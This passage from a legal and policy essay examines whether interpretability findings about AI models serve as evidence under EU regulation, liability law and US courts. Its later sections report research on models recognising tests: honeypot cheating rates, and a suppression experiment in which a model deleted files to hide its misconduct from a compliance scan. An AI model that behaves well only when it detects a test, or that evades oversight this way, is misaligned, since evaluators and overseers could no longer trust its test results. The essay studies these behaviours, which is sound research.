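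The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own model is both. Five provisions bear on explanation:

| Provision | Duty | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The provider documents the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms | Authorities |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | The provider assesses the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs | Authorities |
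| Article 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately | Deployers |
| Article 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it | The people in charge of oversight |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected |

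None of these provisions mentions circuits, probes or activations. "General logic" is the phrase that could most easily cover them, and Mahale calls interpretability the obvious source for this part of the documentation. The bank could probably meet the requirement with much less than interpretability findings. Annex IV also requires the documentation to cover what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its different parameters are. A description of the model type, the inputs and the training objective, with a table of SHAP scores, would plausibly meet these requirements.

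The bank would also check that answer itself, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. A supervisor can demand the documentation later, but it can obtain the source code only if the code is necessary for assessing compliance and if tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. The drafters evidently expected supervisors to start from documents and behaviour, and to look inside a system only as a last resort.

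Articles 13 and 14 are meant to help people use a system properly. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools in its requirement that overseers be able to interpret outputs correctly. A bad explanation could defeat this purpose. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* gives the example of a clinical tool that flags a patient as high-risk. LIME, a method related to SHAP, fits a simple approximation to the model's behaviour near one input, and it might show that two biomarkers mattered most. If the model had combined the biomarkers with the patient's age, and LIME's samples had missed this, the doctor would get a clear chart that left out the role of age. The hospital would have the kind of interpretation tool Article 14 envisages, but the doctor would understand the output less well than the chart suggested.

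A person whom the bank refused could ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" under Article 86. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and data protection law already provides much of it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result.

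A company can work that out by rerunning the application with different inputs, without examining the model's internals. But anyone who suspects that an explanation is plausible and unfaithful can rely on the word "actually". If the bank blames the debt ratio and a rerun shows that a better ratio would not have changed the decision, the applicant has grounds to object.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, so an applicant probably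 could not make much use of it before December 2027.

Afroze proposes that future law should give the Act's paperwork consequences in court. For example, courts could presume that evidence from a forensic AI system is inadmissible if the system's technical documentation is missing. The proposal concerns evidence that an AI system produces, but a similar argument could help the mortgage applicant, who might ask a European court to hold it against the bank if the bank cannot produce its file.

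### General-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that it complies.

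The Code's safety chapter gives examples of suitable evaluation methods, such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and "model organisms", the kind of model used in planted-behaviour tests. Circuits, probes and attribution maps are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended. A company could add them if they met the Code's general requirements for evaluations, which include reproducibility and external validity (whether a result carries over from the test to real use). The brain-scan expert's evidence in *Semrau* failed to meet a similar requirement for external validity.

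The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. An evaluator can learn little about a trained network from source code without the weights. The article does not mention weights or activations, but "appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to cover them. The Office therefore probably has the power to examine a model's internals, but no provider is expressly required to submit findings about them.

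### Defect, negligence and causation

Regulators try to prevent harm, while liability law decides who pays for it afterwards. Suppose a hospital uses software to read chest X-rays. The software clears a patient who has pneumonia, the hospital sends the patient home, and the infection causes lasting lung damage. An expert then discovers that the software had learned to treat a small mark, which one of the hospital's scanners prints on every image, as a sign of health because few of that scanner's patients in the training data had pneumonia.

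The patient might claim that the software was defective. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and others ask what an ordinary consumer would expect. A missed diagnosis alone proves little under either approach, because even a good program misses some cases. The shortcut is better evidence because it shows a fault in the design that would affect other patients scanned on the same machine. If the developer could have cropped out the mark before training without losing accuracy, the patient can also point to an alternative design.

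For negligence, the patient must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused damage by doing so. American judges sometimes describe breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is careless if

$$B < P\times L$$

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Say a check for shortcuts costs \$20,000 and would have removed a 1% chance of a \$10 million loss. The expected loss is \$100,000, so leaving out the check was careless. Interpretability could affect both sides of the comparison. A finding may show that the probability of harm was higher than the developer assumed, and cheaper methods lower the burden of looking.

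A court might find a developer negligent for not using interpretability at all. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that would have received the weather forecast. The court did not accept the excuse that few tugs carried such radios at the time. A patient's lawyer could argue that a developer who never looked for shortcuts was negligent in the same way. The comparison works only if the method is dependable, as radios were for receiving forecasts. The developer could reply that a probe might well have failed to detect the mark on the X-rays, and that testing the software separately on each scanner's images would have been simpler.

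A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated that kind of harm, so the date of a finding matters more than its sophistication. If the developer's engineers had noticed the shortcut a year before the accident and left a note in their files, the patient would have little need for an expert on circuits. A finding that an expert makes for the trial does not show what the developer knew. At most it shows that somebody could have discovered the problem, and only if the method existed when the developer sold the software. This gives companies a reason to avoid internal investigations, since each one may produce a document that a future claimant could use.

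The patient also has to prove causation, meaning that the shortcut caused the wrong reading and that the wrong reading caused the injury. An expert can check the first link with a behavioural test, by erasing the mark from the image and running the software again. Findings about the model's internals are more useful when the expert cannot edit the suspected factor out of the input, as with race in the mortgage case. Such findings cannot show that the wrong reading caused the injury. If the doctor had decided to send the patient home before seeing the software's reading, the patient loses on causation.

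### The new EU Product Liability Directive

American courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software as a product, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Under the new directive, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was at fault.

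The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data. Discrimination does not by itself trigger liability, so the mortgage applicant could not use it. (The applicant could rely on the EU's Racial Equality Directive. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, that law requires the defendant to prove that there was none.)

Under Article 9, the injured patient could ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which may matter as much as the disclosure when the evidence is a file of weights.

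Article 10 eases the claimant's burden of proof. The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Because of the second ground, a developer that ignored a relevant duty under the AI Act may face a presumption of defect. The court must also presume the causal link if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.

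A further presumption deals with complexity. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, despite disclosure, and shows that they are likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient might therefore succeed with ordinary evidence, such as a run of missed pneumonias from the same scanner, without explaining the shortcut.

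The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and evidence about the software's internals may then become more valuable to defendants than to claimants. A developer who says that the software had no defect, or that the defect played no part in this reading, is trying to prove a negative. Behavioural tests may be enough for a single reading. If the software still clears the patient after somebody erases the mark, the mark did not make the difference. Ruling out every hidden fault would require a complete account of the computation, which interpretability researchers cannot yet supply.

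Better interpretability could also make the presumption harder for claimants to obtain. If any competent expert could explain the software after a week with the disclosed weights, a developer would argue that proof was no longer excessively difficult. The claimant might reply that hiring the expert is itself difficult.

Article 11 gives developers a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under their control. Member states can restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a developer gains nothing by not looking for defects, whereas in negligence law ignorance can sometimes help. A published method that reliably finds shortcuts in medical software would weaken the defence for every developer in that market, including those that had never heard of the method.

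### The Justice Department memo

On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company. Robinson (2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche directs them to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of how people directed and supervised it, including any warnings.

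Robinson's example is an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. Prosecutors would ask whether independent staff could reconstruct those steps across the systems involved. They would also ask whether the company had a reasonable case for choices such as zero data retention, under which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs.

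The memo thus calls for records of what happened, not an explanation of the mechanism inside the model that produced it. A company could satisfy a prosecutor with complete logs even if it did not know why its agent changed the price. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that it creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology or testing method.

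Findings about a model's internals could still matter to a prosecutor indirectly. Under the memo, unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, so for most offences prosecutors must still prove what somebody at the company knew or deliberately avoided knowing. If a manager read a probe's warning and ignored it, that would be relevant to proving knowledge. The company would be better placed if it had acted on the warning, because prosecutors may treat detecting a problem, correcting it promptly and reporting it as strong evidence that its compliance programme worked.

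An interpretability expert would need many of the same records as the prosecutor. To rerun the agent's decision with one signal removed, the expert needs the exact model version, the full prompt and whatever the agent's tools returned that night. If the company kept none of these, nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or rerun its decision.

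## The case for accepting evidence from inside a model

A prosecutor can learn from complete logs what an agent did, but not whether a model that behaved well in testing will behave well in use. The strongest argument for examining internals is that a model may be able to distinguish testing from use. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results will look exactly like those of a model that always behaves well.

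At least one current model does seem to change its behaviour in this way. The outside researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, which is a test that tempts a model to misbehave. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative. Still, an auditor who had run only the version with the extra line would have reported a model that seldom cheats. (The comparison needed no access to the model's internals, as opponents of this argument can fairly point out.)

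### Why outputs may not be enough

The argument that outside auditors need more than outputs goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and lets the auditor train the model further or compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a little documentation.

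A black-box auditor has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, because there are far too many to try them all. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can use them to search for inputs that make it fail, and may find strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to try. Further training can also reveal abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Neither technique produces an interpretability finding, so much of the case for white-box access would still hold if interpretability failed.

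The part of the case that depends on interpretability is proving that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot will flatter its users' politics. Black-box tests can only provide examples in which it did not. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to tailor its answers to, which is stronger evidence than any number of good answers. The logic is sound, but an auditor will rarely get that result, because a capable model will nearly always carry information that the user has just typed. A classifier that fails to find it may simply be too weak.

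*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This gives outputs a real advantage over an attribution map, but the advantage disappears if the model detects that the questions come from an auditor, because its answers then show only how it behaves during an audit.

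Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of this point in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also argues that opacity has stalled the debate about dangerous AI. Nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, so one side has only theoretical arguments, which the other finds unconvincing. In the long term, he wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie.

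Amodei proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing, but he did not ask the law to require such scans. He thought the practice was too undeveloped for it to be clear what a law should tell companies to do. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, while Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. With 2027 weeks away, the published results fall well short of that goal. An auditor using Anthropic's written-explanation tool still missed a planted motive at least 85% of the time. Amodei also has a commercial interest in interpretability, and wrote that Anthropic would try to make it a selling point in industries that need explanations.

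### The suppression experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, contains the most useful example so far of internal evidence in a safety report. It describes 100 honeypot scenarios. In one, the model works as an assistant at a company and learns that a compliance scan will expose its own misconduct, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The model misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, but this perfect score was hard to interpret because the model remarked in more than 80 of them that it seemed to be in a test.

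The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this recognition. They chose ten sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made four more directions by subtraction, for example by taking the activations for a sentence announcing a real scenario away from those for a sentence announcing a fictional one. Then they pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every step of its processing:

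$$h' = h-\alpha v$$

where *h* is the original activation, *v* the chosen direction and *α* the strength of the push. Repeating the tests with each direction suppressed gave these results:

| Test | Runs in which the unaltered model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Highest misbehaviour with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few per cent |
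| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Most of the directions raised misbehaviour on the honeypots to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero, so quoting the highest of fourteen results exaggerates the effect somewhat. But the researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength, and none produced misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. The control is weaker for the four directions made by subtraction, because their strengths varied.

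One of those four produced the example that best supports looking inside the model. In the compliance scan scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. With the testing direction suppressed, it deleted them. An auditor could not have learned from the original answer that test recognition might have contributed to the refusal.

Anthropic gives several caveats. The researchers tuned the strengths by trial and error, aiming for the largest effect that did not garble the output. A direction might mix test recognition with something closer to ethics, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. The push might also have damaged the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The researchers also ran an earlier version 1,000 times to see whether the same features mattered in an unaltered model. The features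 predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. That is a fair reading, and nobody could have established it from the score of zero. The 8–9% figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in use, because customers do not use a model with a direction suppressed. Nor does the finding imply that the model was scheming, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less often on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. Anthropic nevertheless recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release, which went further than Amodei had that spring.

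Test recognition also led Anthropic to withhold full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

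### System cards in 2026

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, the model showed internal signs of recognising a test in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing these signs made it more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even then, it misbehaved less than two older, unaltered models. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios is a more reliable guide, but this is true only if the method seldom misses test recognition.

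In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A probe could establish that the model makes this distinction, but a regulator with only that evidence could not tell whether the model merely recognises tests or also behaves better because of them.

The newest card has larger numbers and less of this kind of evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect test recognition to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results:

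| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that the card offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. The complaint is a serious one. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and Fable 5.2 is the model that cheated far less when peralice mentioned a benchmark. A regulator could learn more from the 8–9% of 2025, which came from changing the model and measuring the result, than from the 43%, which depends on a judge's reading of internal signals.

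OpenAI faces the same problem. Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found test recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The methods differ, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 43%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on test recognition and the limits of its monitoring.

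Developers still seem to give findings from inside models a modest role in their overall conclusions. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This stated reason concerned what the models had done and included no evidence from probes or circuits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low".

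### Imperfect evidence and methods that agree

Supporters can concede most of these weaknesses and still argue for admission, because courts do not require certainty from an expert. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". Judges have long admitted fingerprint comparisons, although a council of scientific advisers to President Obama concluded in 2016 that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 on one study's data and 1 in 18 on another's. Supporters argue that if juries can weigh a fingerprint examiner's testimony, they can also weigh an interpretability researcher's.

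The comparison is weaker than it appears because someone had measured those error rates, and a lawyer could question the witness about them. Rule 702 also requires the judge to find the method reliable before leaving its remaining weaknesses to cross-examination. The argument works best for limited testimony. An expert could describe the Sonnet 4.5 experiment and give the rates with and without suppression, without drawing further conclusions. The other side could then raise the trial-and-error tuning in front of the jury.

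Supporters add that a finding need not stand alone. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has some hidden motive, and that a method flags 80% of the models that have it and 10% of those that do not. A flag is then eight times as likely from a model with the motive as from one without. In general, for a hypothesis *H* and two independent findings,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }H)}$$

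The starting odds are 1 to 99. One flag raises them to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%. A second flag from an equally good and independent method raises them to 64 to 99, or 39%, and a third such flag brings the probability to 84%. Three methods that each provide weak evidence alone can therefore make a strong case together. But if the second and third methods make all the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at about 7%.

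The value of agreement between methods therefore depends on whether they can be wrong separately, as some of those in the Sonnet 4.5 investigation could. Besides suppressing directions, the researchers compared the output scores of Sonnet 4.5 with those of an older model and exaggerated the difference. This made the model mention more often, and often sooner, that it was being tested. The technique uses no features or labels, so a mislabelled feature could not have affected the result. Other agreement in the same investigation counts for less. The researchers found some of their features by looking for ones that lined up with the directions they had made by subtraction, so the two kinds of direction could be expected to behave alike.

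The same concern applies to the people and models that judge the evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the evaluators in that card came largely from the same model family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Barez and colleagues treat internal and behavioural evidence as complementary. This is probably the most promising combination, because an error in labelling a feature would not obviously affect a behavioural test. Both kinds of evidence still have to support the same claim, so evidence that a model recognises tests does not corroborate evidence that it cheats.

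### A chatbot and a distressed user

Suppose a woman talks to a companion chatbot for six weeks. She never tells it that she is in trouble, but she jokes about not sleeping, stops mentioning her friends and asks what would happen if she gave up her medication. The chatbot encourages her to trust her instincts. She stops taking the medication, ends up in hospital and sues the developer for negligence. Her expert replays the stored conversation through the same version of the model and finds that a feature labelled "user in distress" was strongly active from the third week. Her lawyer offers this finding as evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

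The expert can safely testify that the model's activations distinguished these messages from ordinary ones if the feature has passed tests on other conversations. Those tests should include sad fiction and everyday grumbling, which might activate the same feature. To say that the signal influenced the chatbot's replies, the expert would have to suppress it and show that the replies change. If suppressing it makes the chatbot even less careful, the signal had some protective effect, though not enough, and that finding would help the developer's defense.

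The finding also somewhat supports the claim that the developer could have detected users in her position. A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so running one may cost little, and a low burden helps a claimant under the *Carroll Towing* formula. As with the X-ray software, the argument requires that the method was available while the product was in service.

This does not mean that the developer knew about her. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees and other agents learn in the course of their work, but a model is neither an employee nor an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An active feature is more like a reading on a gauge that nobody had connected to a display. If the developer had been running a distress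 probe and sending its alerts to a safety team, however, the alerts and the record of who received them could show that the company had notice.

Foreseeability doesn't depend on what the model represented, and the claimant can show it with earlier complaints, published research or the company's own risk assessments. If the distress is obvious from the messages, a jury can recognize it by reading them. The internal finding adds most when the signs were subtle and the developer argues that no software could have detected them.

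Developers' language can blur the difference between a representation and knowledge. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. This shorthand is fairly harmless among researchers, but in a courtroom it could suggest a guilty mind, when the analyses concern activity inside the model during the action. The sentence is much better evidence that Anthropic knew its model sometimes acts recklessly.

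The woman's lawyer might also ask the chatbot whether it had noticed her distress. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence. The statement must be about the model that produces it, and the state it reports must be part of what caused the statement. She traced such statements through the training of two families of small open models, using about 90,000 generated continuations, and found no model that met both conditions. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from most of the training text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers had chosen. Her argument applies to denials as much as admissions, so the developer could not rely on the chatbot's assurance that it had noticed nothing. An internal finding has an advantage here because an expert can change the signal and see whether the model's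 behaviour changes.

### The developer's evidence about its own product

Nearly all the figures from inside Claude come from Anthropic, which sells it, so an auditor would discount them and a sceptic might reject them altogether. Unfavourable findings should still count as evidence, because companies rarely invent results that make their own products look worse. The Sonnet 4.5 system card reports a perfect score on Anthropic's honeypots, but it also includes an experiment that made the score look less impressive. A reader can accept that experiment without accepting the card's claim that Sonnet 4.5 is very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released.

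American evidence law draws a similar distinction. A party's own statement is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against that party, so a claimant can usually overcome a hearsay objection to a damaging passage in a system card. A developer cannot use this rule to offer its own card as proof of safety. It would normally have to call the researchers, whose testimony would be subject to Rule 702 and cross-examination. The developer still chooses which experiments to run and publish, however, and a claimant cannot quote unpublished results.

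Outsiders can check the methods on models whose weights are public. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes to detect when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, recognizes a test, and found that the probes generalized to other test and deployment prompts. Probes also avoid the need to ask a model whether it is being tested, which may give it the idea. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes similar work on models that researchers had trained to act differently in tests. These studies make Anthropic's method more credible, but they cannot confirm its figures for Claude because the outsiders do not have Claude's weights.

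Outside testing of Claude has not filled this gap. The METR findings that Anthropic cited in September concerned the model's ability to do AI research. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer could let auditors examine a model on its own premises or through a restricted interface, so the weights never leave its servers. They add that developers might refuse unless the law requires it, because an auditor with that much access might find weaknesses that damage the company's reputation or expose it to liability.

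## The case for relying on tests or simpler models instead

Access to a model's weights matters less if nobody needs to look inside the model. Some writers think a court's trust in an AI system can rest on tests, which outsiders can often run without the weights. Others want institutions to make important decisions only with models simple enough for people to read. Both groups give after-the-fact explanations at most a minor role.

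### Testing in place of explanation

Feigenson and Carney (2025), in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, wrote for lawyers who might use AI to sharpen a blurry video or reconstruct an accident. They set three requirements for an explanation of such a system's output:

- fidelity: it reasonably represents what the system did to produce the output;
- understandability: the person receiving it can understand it;
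- sufficiency: it is detailed enough to justify the output for the question at hand.

It is hard to meet all three at once. A printout of every calculation behind a mortgage refusal would have perfect fidelity, but no juror could follow it. A SHAP chart is easy to follow but can lack both fidelity and sufficiency. Feigenson and Carney expect most explanations of generative AI to leave an "analytical gap" of the kind that got the experts' testimony excluded in *Joiner*. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several fields of law and found that current methods fall short of them, especially on correctness and estimates of confidence.

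Feigenson and Carney think a court should admit expert testimony based on a system nobody can fully explain if independent tests show that the system is accurate and gives consistent results for the same inputs. Ideally, the tests would be peer-reviewed. Without credible test data, they would probably exclude the testimony, however good the explanation was. They concede that nobody seemed to have published tests of generative models that would satisfy *Daubert*.

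They borrow a comparison from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook. A passenger must choose between an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, and a well-maintained one that has made 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation. Most people would presumably choose the second. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), the philosopher Peters defends opaque AI in science on related grounds. Scientists who generalise from data always risk being wrong, even without AI, so some uncertainty about how a system reached its result need not rule out trusting it.

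American courts have already relied on tests of software that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. *AI Takes the Stand* notes that two federal appeals courts applied the *Daubert* factors to such programs. In one case, *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit allowed the evidence, citing a study in which the program was tested on the DNA of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture and correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time. In 2024, a Washington State judge was less receptive to a video that a defendant's expert had enhanced with AI. The judge, quoted by Garrett (2025) in *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence*, worried about a "trial within a trial" over a process that other experts could not review.

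Jurs and DeVito (2024), in *Machines Like Me*, set out the same three criteria a year before Feigenson and Carney, but they reject testing as a substitute. They want an expert to trace how the system got from its general design to its conclusion in the case. They argue that a judge who admits a neural network's "match" without knowing how the network produced it violates *Daubert* by accepting a result without its scientific foundation. This seems too strict, because testing and error rates are themselves *Daubert* factors. The draft note to Rule 707 is closer to Feigenson and Carney's position, since it allows validation studies to make up for a missing explanation.

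Rewald and Simon proposed a possible compromise in December 2025, an "explainable-enough" standard for digital evidence that AI has affected. They accept that full transparency is often impossible, so investigators would instead record the tools they used and make their method as reproducible as the technology allows. The threshold could vary with the type of evidence and change as AI becomes more transparent. Daniel Capra, the law professor who is reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, told its members to consider the idea when deciding what to do about unexplained AI output.

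The proposed standard would have helped in *Weber*, where the expert could not remember what he had typed into Copilot. But a complete record of how someone obtained a result does not show that the result is right. An analyst could log every setting used to run a verbaliser and still get a false statement about the model. The standard would work better as an addition to testing than as a replacement.

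### What a Munich court inferred from song lyrics

A German copyright case shows how much a court can learn about a model's contents from its outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns from their training data as a whole and do not store particular texts.

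On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, according to the summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court treated both the memorisation and the chatbot's output as copying (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers preparing training data but not training the model. GEMA won an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed a further claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, 2025, *Regional Court of Munich I*).

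GEMA won its case against OpenAI without having to show where in the weights the lyrics were. The judges compared the original lyrics with the chatbot's answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Klos (2025) reports in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the argument was only about whether the models had memorised them. Without that fact, which many claimants would lack, GEMA would have had to work harder to exclude other explanations, such as a chatbot that looks up lyrics on the web. A circuit diagram would have added little, and it could not have settled whether numbers from which a program can regenerate a song count as a "copy", which is a question of law.

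In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a company that generates music with AI. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the judges reasoned that the model contains copies of songs because people can get the songs back out of it. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original.

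The Suno ruling and *Getty Images v. Stability AI* had conflicting outcomes, which The Freelance, a British journalists' newsletter, calls a direct contradiction, but the evidence in the two cases was different. In *Getty*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty accepted that the finished model stored none of its pictures, and argued that the model was still an infringing copy because making it involved copying. The judge therefore did not have to infer from outputs what the model had memorised.

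Neither dispute is over. The summary of the GEMA case lists an appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to present its case to the Court of Appeal.

The Munich method can show that a model has memorized a text but can't rule it out. If ChatGPT had not produced the lyrics of "Atemlos", they could still have been stored in its weights, because a developer can add a filter that blocks song lyrics without changing the weights.

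### What a good test record leaves out

The aircraft comparison makes testing look stronger than it is. If an aircraft has a probability *p* of crashing on each flight, its chance of completing 100 flights safely is

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

If the risk of a crash were 3% per flight, the chance of 100 safe flights in a row would be about 5%. A record of 100 safe flights is therefore fairly good evidence that the risk is below 3%, but an airline with a risk close to that would lose aircraft every day. Aviation regulators require engineering analysis as well as test flights, so real passengers never have to choose between the two, as they do in Russell and Norvig's example.

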